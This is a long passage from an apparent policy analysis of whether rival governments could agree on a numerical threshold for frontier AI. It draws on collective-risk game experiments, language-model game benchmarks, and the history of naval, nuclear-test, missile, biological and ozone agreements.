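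People were also less likely to keep their pledges when the target was uncertain. When they knew the target, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. The two groups that failed each had one member who bought far fewer. When only the target was uncertain, the average proposal rose from 152 chips to 166 and the pledges added up to about 158, but 82% of players bought fewer than they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had made their proposals to get others to buy chips. Joint declarations by governments about a danger whose threshold is unknown, such as the one in Seoul, are probably also a poor guide to what those governments will do.

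### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

The same reasoning shows how narrow the range must be for another chip to be worth buying. If the target could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, so it is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This covers the €1 price only if W is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to two versions of the earlier experiment.

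| Target (chips) | Width of range | Average bought by group | Players who kept their pledge | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third row, no group bought enough chips to have any chance. Ten groups per version is a small sample, but the drop occurs where the theory predicts.

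In this experiment, the limit is about a tenth of the target, but it depends on the size of the loss and the price of the last chips. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and even the widest range should allow cooperation. This prediction remains theoretical because nobody in the experiment faced such a loss.

### Repeated play and early warnings

Those students chose once, whereas governments can watch each other and respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play Milinski's ten-round game, with proposals and pledges added before rounds one and six. Groups that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster when they knew the target was $120, but a 42% chance when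 it could be anywhere from $0 to $240.

Most of that difference would have appeared even if all groups had paid the same amount. Groups that knew the target contributed $119 on average, which would have given a group with the uncertain target only a 50% chance of reaching it. Groups with the uncertain target contributed $101, about 15% less, whereas uncertainty had halved contributions in the one-shot game. An earlier repeated experiment, by Dannenberg and colleagues in 2015, produced almost the same result. Uncertainty about the target therefore seems to reduce contributions less when people can see each other paying.

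In two further versions, players learned halfway through that the target lay in a narrower range. A range of $84 to $156 made no difference. With a range of $108 to $132, the chance of escape was 61% rather than 42%, but with so few groups the difference could be luck. Players in that version could have removed all risk by paying $22 each instead of $20, but only two groups in ten paid enough. Better tests of where AI becomes dangerous might help governments cooperate in the same way, but the tests would have to be precise, and governments might still gamble on the middle estimate.

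The players in all these experiments knew how likely each possible location of the danger threshold was, which nobody knows for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do better when they know these odds, while others find no significant difference.

### Unequal players

The United States and China would start from unequal positions. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality to Milinski's game by having a computer make the first three rounds of payments. In the unequal versions, it took €12 each from half the players and nothing from the rest, leaving the poor with €28 and the rich with €40. In some versions, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to pay. Players knew the target, and a group that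 missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything.

Without announcements, five of ten equal groups succeeded but only two of ten unequal ones. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. With so few groups, the rise from two to six could be chance. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, also found that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups, though it didn't change the behavior of committed free riders.

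In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players paid more in the later rounds, until rich and poor had each given about €20. In the groups that failed, the poor gave €18 in total and the rich €13. If everyone had paid the same from the fourth round on, the rich would have ended with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor could expect the same €14 if nobody paid anything more, so they had little reason to prefer equal payments. China would similarly have little reason to prefer a freeze on computing capacity to no deal. Among the poor, 90% thought the rich should pay more, but only 62% of the rich agreed.

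### Experiments on an AI race

None of these games includes a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players who chose safe development moved forward one step, while those who chose unsafe development moved one and a half steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won a prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

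People played no more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would. The payoffs listed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) may explain why. If both players always choose safe development in a race of nine rounds, the average length, each earns 9 points plus half of the 100-point prize, for a total of 59. If one player instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player gets the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous version, and can expect about 99 points. The rival has the same reason to catch up, and if both always choose unsafe development, each can expect about 7 points.

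Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely in one of the two fullest statistical models, but the effect was not significant in the other, and for players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

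The race experiment also had no shared disaster, because a setback hurt only the player who had won. The climate games did have one, but their players were not rivals. Governments negotiating over frontier AI face both rivalry and the risk of a shared disaster, and none of these experiments combines the two.

### Language models as players

Researchers can run such games thousands of times at low cost by using language models as the players. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 stories about high-stakes dilemmas, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against itself. Both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas on average, with a range from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In the stag hunts, they reached the better outcome 57% of the time. When the researchers removed the story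 and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about nine times in ten.

Telling the models that a trusted mediator had advised both sides raised the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only three. In games of chicken, where the worst outcome occurs if neither side yields, that outcome rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models that expected the other side to yield often did not yield themselves.

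Games played by language models are weak evidence about governments. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the AI race game and found that a model could repeat the rules yet lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff. Rewording the same game also changed its choices. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to study theories of international relations but does not claim that the models behave like states. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study in which 35 open models played Milinski's game and made choices that were far from the best for the group.

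### From the laboratory to frontier AI

Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it lets a novice release a pathogen, so the AI case resembles the versions of these games in which the threshold was uncertain and players did badly. Narrow limits still offer some hope, because a state gives up less by observing them and so has reason to hold back under wider uncertainty. Suppose a state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next W steps in capability. Each step then adds an expected loss of 100/W. If a step gains the state 30 units in the race, restraint is worthwhile only when W is about 3 or less. If the limit covers only help with pathogens and a step past it gains 3 units, restraint is worthwhile up to a W of about 33.

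The reassuring result about uncertain damage is harder to apply to governments. Every possible loss in that experiment was at least €10, nearly twice the €5.25 cost of a fair share, so every player had reason to avoid the disaster. Two governments may not both believe that an AI catastrophe would hurt them more than holding back would.

Rivalry also makes agreement harder for governments than for the players in these experiments. A student who keeps an extra €5 gains no power over the others, but a state that ignores a limit may gain power over its rivals. Players saw exactly what everyone had paid, while governments can't see everything a rival's AI laboratories are building.

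Governments have some advantages over the players in these experiments. Two states are less likely to include a defector than ten students are. Two of the 200 players who knew the target fell far short of their pledges, and at that rate about one in ten groups of ten would include such a player, compared with one in fifty pairs. Governments can also negotiate for months instead of exchanging two numbers. It is less clear which way the small stakes and the student players bias the results. A country would lose far more than €15 in a catastrophe, which should favour restraint, but the officials who decide may be out of office before it happens.

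Governments could also choose an exact line, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, without knowing where the danger begins. The students could similarly agree on 200 chips, which guaranteed safety, and 29% of them proposed that total when only the target was uncertain. It didn't work because a player who bought a few fewer chips raised the risk only slightly and faced no other penalty. A developer that goes slightly past an agreed line would be in the same position. An exact line makes a violation easier to recognise, but somebody still has to punish it. The players had no way to impose penalties, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where fear of the disaster isn't enough, countries need to create penalties, such as trade restrictions on those that stay outside a treaty.

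## The arms-control record of numerical limits between rivals

Rival governments have agreed on exact numerical limits for more than a century, usually without knowing where the real danger began. This record is relevant to a shared AI threshold because it shows how governments chose each limit, why they accepted it, how they checked compliance, how they evaded it and how it ended.

### Battleships by the ton

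After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building, scrap particular ships and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio. The treaty they signed with France and Italy three months later (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons.

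These numbers were based on the powers' existing fleets. Of the ships the treaty let the five powers keep, only Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, exceeded the limit for new ships. The next largest, Japan's *Mutsu* and *Nagato*, were 33,800 tons each.

Japanese strategists doubted that they could win a war with 60% of the American tonnage. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the delegation changed its mind after the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, asked for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific islands, which would leave an advancing American fleet without forward bases. Japan accepted the American ratio and got a version of the freeze in return. Katō also saw that the treaty would shrink an American fleet that threatened Japanese interests, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's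 cables, so Hughes's team knew what ratio Japan would settle for. A weaker power can evidently accept a less favorable limit if it gets something else it values, as China might if a limit on AI came with access to chips.

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch, and the powers agreed to tell each other about new ones. Navies mostly got round the limits legally. The treaty held other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number, so navies competed in cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to close this gap. One in London in 1930 closed it with a compromise that gave Japan almost 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. There was also some outright cheating. Japan announced its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500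 tons and built them considerably heavier.

The London compromise split Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced it through against the navy's hardliners, and an assassin shot him six weeks later. The hardliners took over the navy and demanded parity, and in January 1936, when the limits had lasted about fourteen years, the Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the ratios had by then become a measure of national status, and governments had started to see warship spending as a way out of the Depression.

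### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The closest precedent for an AI capability threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade arguing about whether one of them had exceeded its limit. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. It banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

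*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was chosen. The head of the American arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The 150-kiloton limit interfered least with American weapons programmes. It also took away a Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas while the Soviets could use a remote Arctic island.

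Both leaders wanted the summit to produce an agreement. They delayed the limit until 1976, which gave their laboratories almost two years to test bigger warheads first. American tests in that period reached two to seven times the future limit. AI companies would have the same reason to hurry if governments announced a threshold long before applying it.

Because nobody can predict a nuclear test's yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

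**Measuring a bomb from far away.** An underground explosion shakes the ground, and seismologists turn the magnitude of the waves, M, into a yield in kilotons, q, with the formula

M = A + B log q + bias.

Seismologists derive the constants A and B from explosions of known yield, and the bias term corrects for differences in rock. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. The Americans had a warning in 1965 that such differences could distort yield estimates, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

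The American values were secret, but if B were 0.75 and the true bias were 0.3, every explosion would look 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, times its actual size without a correction. A legal 100-kiloton test would seem to be about 250 kilotons. With half the correction, it would seem to be about 158 kilotons and still look like a violation.

When the United States estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, it applied roughly half the correction for geology that the data suggested. The scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring centre accepted in 1977 that a correction was necessary, but recommended the smaller one because it didn't want to underestimate a Soviet test. This reduced the chance of missing an illegal test but raised the chance that a legal one would look illegal. During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Yields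 of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reached a similar conclusion in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study of seismic verification. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts measured American tests the same way, about as many had estimates above it. This is the pattern one would expect if both countries were testing up to the limit but not past it.

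Even with the right correction, individual readings of a test's yield vary. Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a country cheating with a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading of 150 or below.

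Repeated cheating is even harder to hide. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. A state that ran ten such tests would have almost no chance of all ten being measured at or below 150, and about a 74% chance of at least one being measured above 300. But an honest state that ran ten tests at exactly 150 would have a 22% chance of at least one measurement above 300, so a single high measurement is weak evidence of cheating. For AI, this favours judging a country by its record over many models, in cases where a single breach would do limited harm.

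*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, made a serious opposing case that remote seismology wasn't accurate enough to verify the limit. Defense officials added that most Soviet long-range missiles carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, so even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons would have been useful to the Soviet Union. The accuracy needed depends on how much a missed violation matters, which the Office of Technology Assessment called a political judgement.

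Politics also drove the technical argument. The Carter administration set the treaty aside because it wanted a ban on all tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts. The Reagan administration didn't want a complete ban, and it asked for a new measurement method, CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could be about as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

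CORRTEX works only if the host country announces the test and lets foreigners in, so it can't detect a secret test. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued it for that reason, since time spent on it would delay a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute over verification was largely a means of delay. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran seismic stations in Kazakhstan and favoured a test ban, but the official's account supports their conclusion.

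Under the treaty, each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests from each testing area, which would have fixed the bias. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and the US Senate wouldn't ratify, partly because senators doubted the measurements.

In December 1987, the two governments agreed to break the deadlock by jointly measuring two explosions, one in each country. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first on 17 August 1988. The test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. CORRTEX, the method the Americans preferred, measured their own bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind the Americans had dismissed, gave 140, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and it may well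 have been, because the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by much less than that method's margin of error.

The Americans could hardly keep treating a reading slightly above 150 kilotons as evidence of cheating. Participants also valued the contact itself. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* page.

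New protocols allowed on-site measurement and seismic monitoring inside the other country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the agreed methods were never needed to settle a dispute about a Soviet test.

The limit held for fourteen years before that, as far as anyone can tell, though neither side gave up much by observing it. Governments that want an AI threshold could carry out joint measurements before agreeing to a treaty. Testing the same model in both countries would be the nearest equivalent of a calibration shot.

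### Limits on what others may have

The naval and test limits reflected what the rivals already had. Two other numbers were based on an estimate of the danger, and both are mainly meant to stop other countries from getting weapons.

In 1987, seven Western industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime. They agreed to refuse, in nearly all cases, to export missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and a missile with a range under 300 km would have little strategic use in most regions. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Each member applies the limit through its own export licences, so the regime belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder (matching national rules).

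Missile sellers soon designed exports to fall just below the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. Russia's export version of its Iskander missile, for example, carries 480 kg for 280 km. China has never been a member of the regime but promised in the early 1990s to respect its limits. It then sold Pakistan parts for the M-11, a missile with an advertised range just under 300 km. The United States imposed sanctions, objecting that the missile could fly farther with a lighter payload that still weighed 500 kg. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability rather than their advertised range. Two governments discussing an AI threshold would similarly have to decide whether to judge a model with the safeguards it ships with or by what it can do once a user has removed them.

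The United States was losing drone sales to China, so in 2020 it stopped applying the Missile Technology Control Regime's near-automatic export refusal to drones slower than 800 km/h. The regime still operates and has made missiles harder to buy, but it didn't stop North Korea or Iran from building them.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use a threshold called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have long called it too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for civilian nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

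A lower significant quantity would be harder to check, and the present one is already difficult to check in large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The worst evasion took place outside the declared sites, where the limit had no effect. In the 1980s Iraq kept its declared material in order while it worked on enrichment in buildings that inspectors never visited. A new protocol in 1997 gave the agency the right to look more widely in countries that accept it.

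Washington and Beijing may likewise find it easier to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists than to limit themselves. But a rule against open-weight models that help with pathogens would also restrict their own companies, especially China's.

### Missiles and warheads

The agreements on long-range and medium-range missiles became more exact as the means of checking them improved.

| Agreement | Main limit | How each side checked | How it ended |
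|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | No missile launchers beyond those already built or under way, with some substitution | Satellites and other intelligence | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it for longer |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, satellites throughout | American withdrawal in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
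| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchange | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because developers keep getting more capability from each FLOP.

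Compliance with a complete ban is easier to judge than compliance with a ceiling, since a single forbidden missile is a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty. But even this ban needed numbers to define what it covered, which was ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. When the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, Russia replied that the missile's range was only 480 km.

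In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit the whole series of treaties with dramatic cuts in the U.S. and Russian arsenals since the Cold War. They write for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties. The end of the Cold War would also have led to some cuts without the treaties.

Verification under New START broke down years before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By 2024, American officials could say only that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*). In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but didn't accept the offer, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.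 The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, warns that losing the data exchange and the standing channel for talks will encourage each side to plan for the worst.

Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). China refused, saying its arsenal was on a "totally different scale", according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* That argument would be weaker for AI, because China's models are only months behind American ones.

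Some restraint continued after the treaty expired. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026) reported that within hours, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would resume the high-level military talks they had suspended in 2021. Negotiators agreed that new arms talks should start quickly, according to Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). A week after the expiry, Russia said it would observe the old limits for as long as Washington did, according to Wolf (2026) of Fox News. The two governments can do this without a treaty, but each must rely solely on its own intelligence to check whether the other is complying.

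### The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. The authority would punish violators, and no great power could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

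The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would destroy their bombs first and work out controls afterwards. This would have required the Americans to disarm on trust. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open their country and give up their bomb project while the Americans still had weapons and know-how. Ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted that December for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Historians still dispute whether either government expected the other to accept.

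The quarrel over Baruch's plan could also sink an AI agreement, with the leader asking for verification before it gives anything up and the follower asking for equality before it admits inspectors. Baruch's plan also had no number that the two sides could adjust until both accepted it, as Kissinger did with the nuclear test limit. The American report behind the plan did separate dangerous activities from safe ones, partly on the assumption that producers could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. Government scientists had to qualify that claim within weeks. A rule that relied on the built-in safeguards of open-weight models would depend on a similar assumption, that users could not remove them.

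Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it later failed. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but sets no numerical limit. A vaccine laboratory needs live pathogens, and the amount depends on its work. The convention also has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

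The major powers accepted these terms because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had already abandoned its biological weapons in 1969, when its officials judged that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an organisation that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a military accident but couldn't prove it, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

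Governments then spent years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. This was the trade-off between transparency and security in the field closest to the pathogen case. The convention remains in force and has probably helped make biological weapons disreputable, but governments couldn't use it to tell whether a determined rival was complying.

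A numerical limit alone wouldn't have made the Biological Weapons Convention work, since a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days. The Seoul statement has the same gap as the convention because it doesn't define "meaningful" help.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Those who draw lessons for AI from this record can point out that bitter rivals accepted limits before they trusted each other, and eventually settled a technical dispute over measurement. Like nuclear weapons, AI also depends on scarce equipment that governments can control. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists discussed the comparison in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they found it useful but incomplete, and doubted that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI.

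A government that has agreed to a limit can impose it on its companies, which weakens the objection that arms control is a poor precedent because governments built the bomb, while private companies lead in AI. The Washington Naval Treaty forbade oversized warships built "within the jurisdiction of" a party, which covered private shipyards, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit commercial plants. Private ownership does make agreement harder to reach, because the companies know more than the officials and can lobby them.

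The theory of why arms control is rare suggests that the overlap of civilian and military uses is a more serious objection, though mainly to a treaty on military AI. It is a weaker objection to a threshold for AI help with pathogens, and nuclear inspectors have worked with a dual-use material for decades.

The specialists also noted that everyone understands what a nuclear explosion does, whereas the risks of AI remain uncertain. *Converging Risks* (2026), a later report from the same organisation, describes three camps, which see AI as overhyped, as a powerful but normal technology, or as the beginning of something that may escape human control. Officials who see AI as overhyped have little reason to accept any limit, whereas no negotiator in 1946 doubted that the bomb worked.

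One of the two most important differences between AI and the weapons covered by earlier treaties is that software is easy to copy. An inspector can watch a navy scrap a ship, but nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted every copy of a model. Limits on AI therefore have to apply more to events, such as training runs and releases, than to stockpiles. Copying also affects how much error an agreement can tolerate. The test-ban treaty could tolerate a few accidental breaches a year because a single test slightly over the limit gave little advantage. But if a company publishes the weights of even one model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen, the harm can't be undone. A factor-of-two uncertainty would be far too large for that danger, unless governments set the threshold well below the point where they expect the danger to begin. The test-ban methods are much better suited to limits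 on training compute, because a small overrun there matters little.

AI also changes faster than the weapons covered by earlier limits. The battleship limit could stand for fourteen years because ships changed slowly. The nuclear test treaty took sixteen years from signature to entry into force, and by then more accurate missiles had made large warheads less important. An AI threshold could be out of date within a year. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that both sides can already monitor, building a better monitoring network than that limit needs, and tightening the limit as confidence grows. For AI this would mean regular revisions, and each one would reopen the bargaining. The naval powers tried to revise their limits three times after 1922. One attempt failed, one succeeded, and one led to a walkout.

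Rivals could observe much of what past arms-control agreements limited. Seismic stations around the world pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, and satellites photograph silos, but a company can test a new model without any outsider noticing. Open-weight models are only a partial exception, because by the time a rival can examine one, it is too late to stop the release.

### Treaties that nobody tried

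Governments leave few records of limits they considered and dropped, so the surviving treaties are a biased sample. Van der Vink and Paine could report the 75-kiloton proposal because Fred Iklé, who ran the American arms-control agency in 1974, described it in a statement to the Senate sixteen years later. Many similar proposals must have been dropped without anyone recording them.

Governments' record of complying with arms-control limits looks better than it is, because they tend to sign limits that barely constrain them, such as a nuclear test threshold that did not impede the American weapons programme. Their compliance is weak evidence of how they would behave under limits that seriously constrained them.

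Some limits that governments never agreed on might have worked. In 1985 the Soviet Union began a 19-month halt to nuclear testing and offered to make it permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found that monitors could reliably detect any test above 10 kilotons, even if the tester tried to hide it, so the obstacle to a much lower limit on test size was not mainly technical. Since nobody knows how many such chances there were, the success rate of past attempts can't serve as the probability that Washington and Beijing would agree on a threshold for AI.

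## The climate and ozone record of limits set against private cost

A threshold for frontier AI would cost companies money, whether or not it also deprived states of a military advantage. Governments have made three main attempts to impose such costs on their industries to protect the atmosphere: the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Montreal worked and Kyoto mostly failed. In Paris, nearly every state accepted a shared limit on warming, but none accepted a limit on its own emissions.

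### Montreal made it expensive to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals once used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to study the problem but set no limits. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then halve it over about a decade. The United States had wanted cuts of up to 95% and the European Community little more than a freeze, and nobody claimed that halving consumption would be enough to make the ozone layer safe.

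When ozone damage turned out to be worse than expected, governments tightened the limits. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, required rich countries to cut CFC consumption to 25% of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996. Two-thirds of the members can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical, and their vote binds the rest without a new treaty. The OECD counts this procedure among the protocol's main innovations. An AI threshold would need a similar procedure.

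The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, and joined in 1991 and 1992 only after the rich members created a fund in 1990 to pay for converting factories. The treaty also let states finish factories they had already started or ordered, provided the plans were written into national law. This suited the Soviet five-year plan. Governments that agree on an AI threshold may have to make the same allowance for training runs already under way.

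The trade rule gave states a further reason to join. Under the original text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, describes such rules as a way to make outsiders want to join and to stop them from benefiting without making the effort.

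Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country 12 units, and its trade in CFCs and goods containing them is worth 30. The country is too small to affect the ozone layer much by itself. Without the trade rule, it saves 12 by staying out, and perhaps more as others join, because its factories can take over business that members' factories give up. With the rule, it loses its trade with members if it stays out, so it should join once they account for more than 40% of that trade. If the fund pays half the cost of conversion, the threshold falls to 20%.

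The trade rule therefore turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each new member gives the next one more reason to join. The treaty could take effect only after states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the group was sure to be large when the penalties began.

South Korea, a big exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join, but it adopted the limits to avoid the trade ban. But it is hard to tell how much the ban contributed overall, because the fund and the substitutes arrived at about the same time.

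The United States did not need such pressure. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and yield benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing cancers. Even if the country had acted alone, its benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. In the terms of the race models, restraint was the dominant strategy because the expected loss without it was so large.

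Industry's interests also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market. American producers feared that Congress would regulate only them, so they preferred an international limit that bound their European competitors too. The companies that lost the CFC business could sell the replacements, and the switch cost much less than many had predicted.

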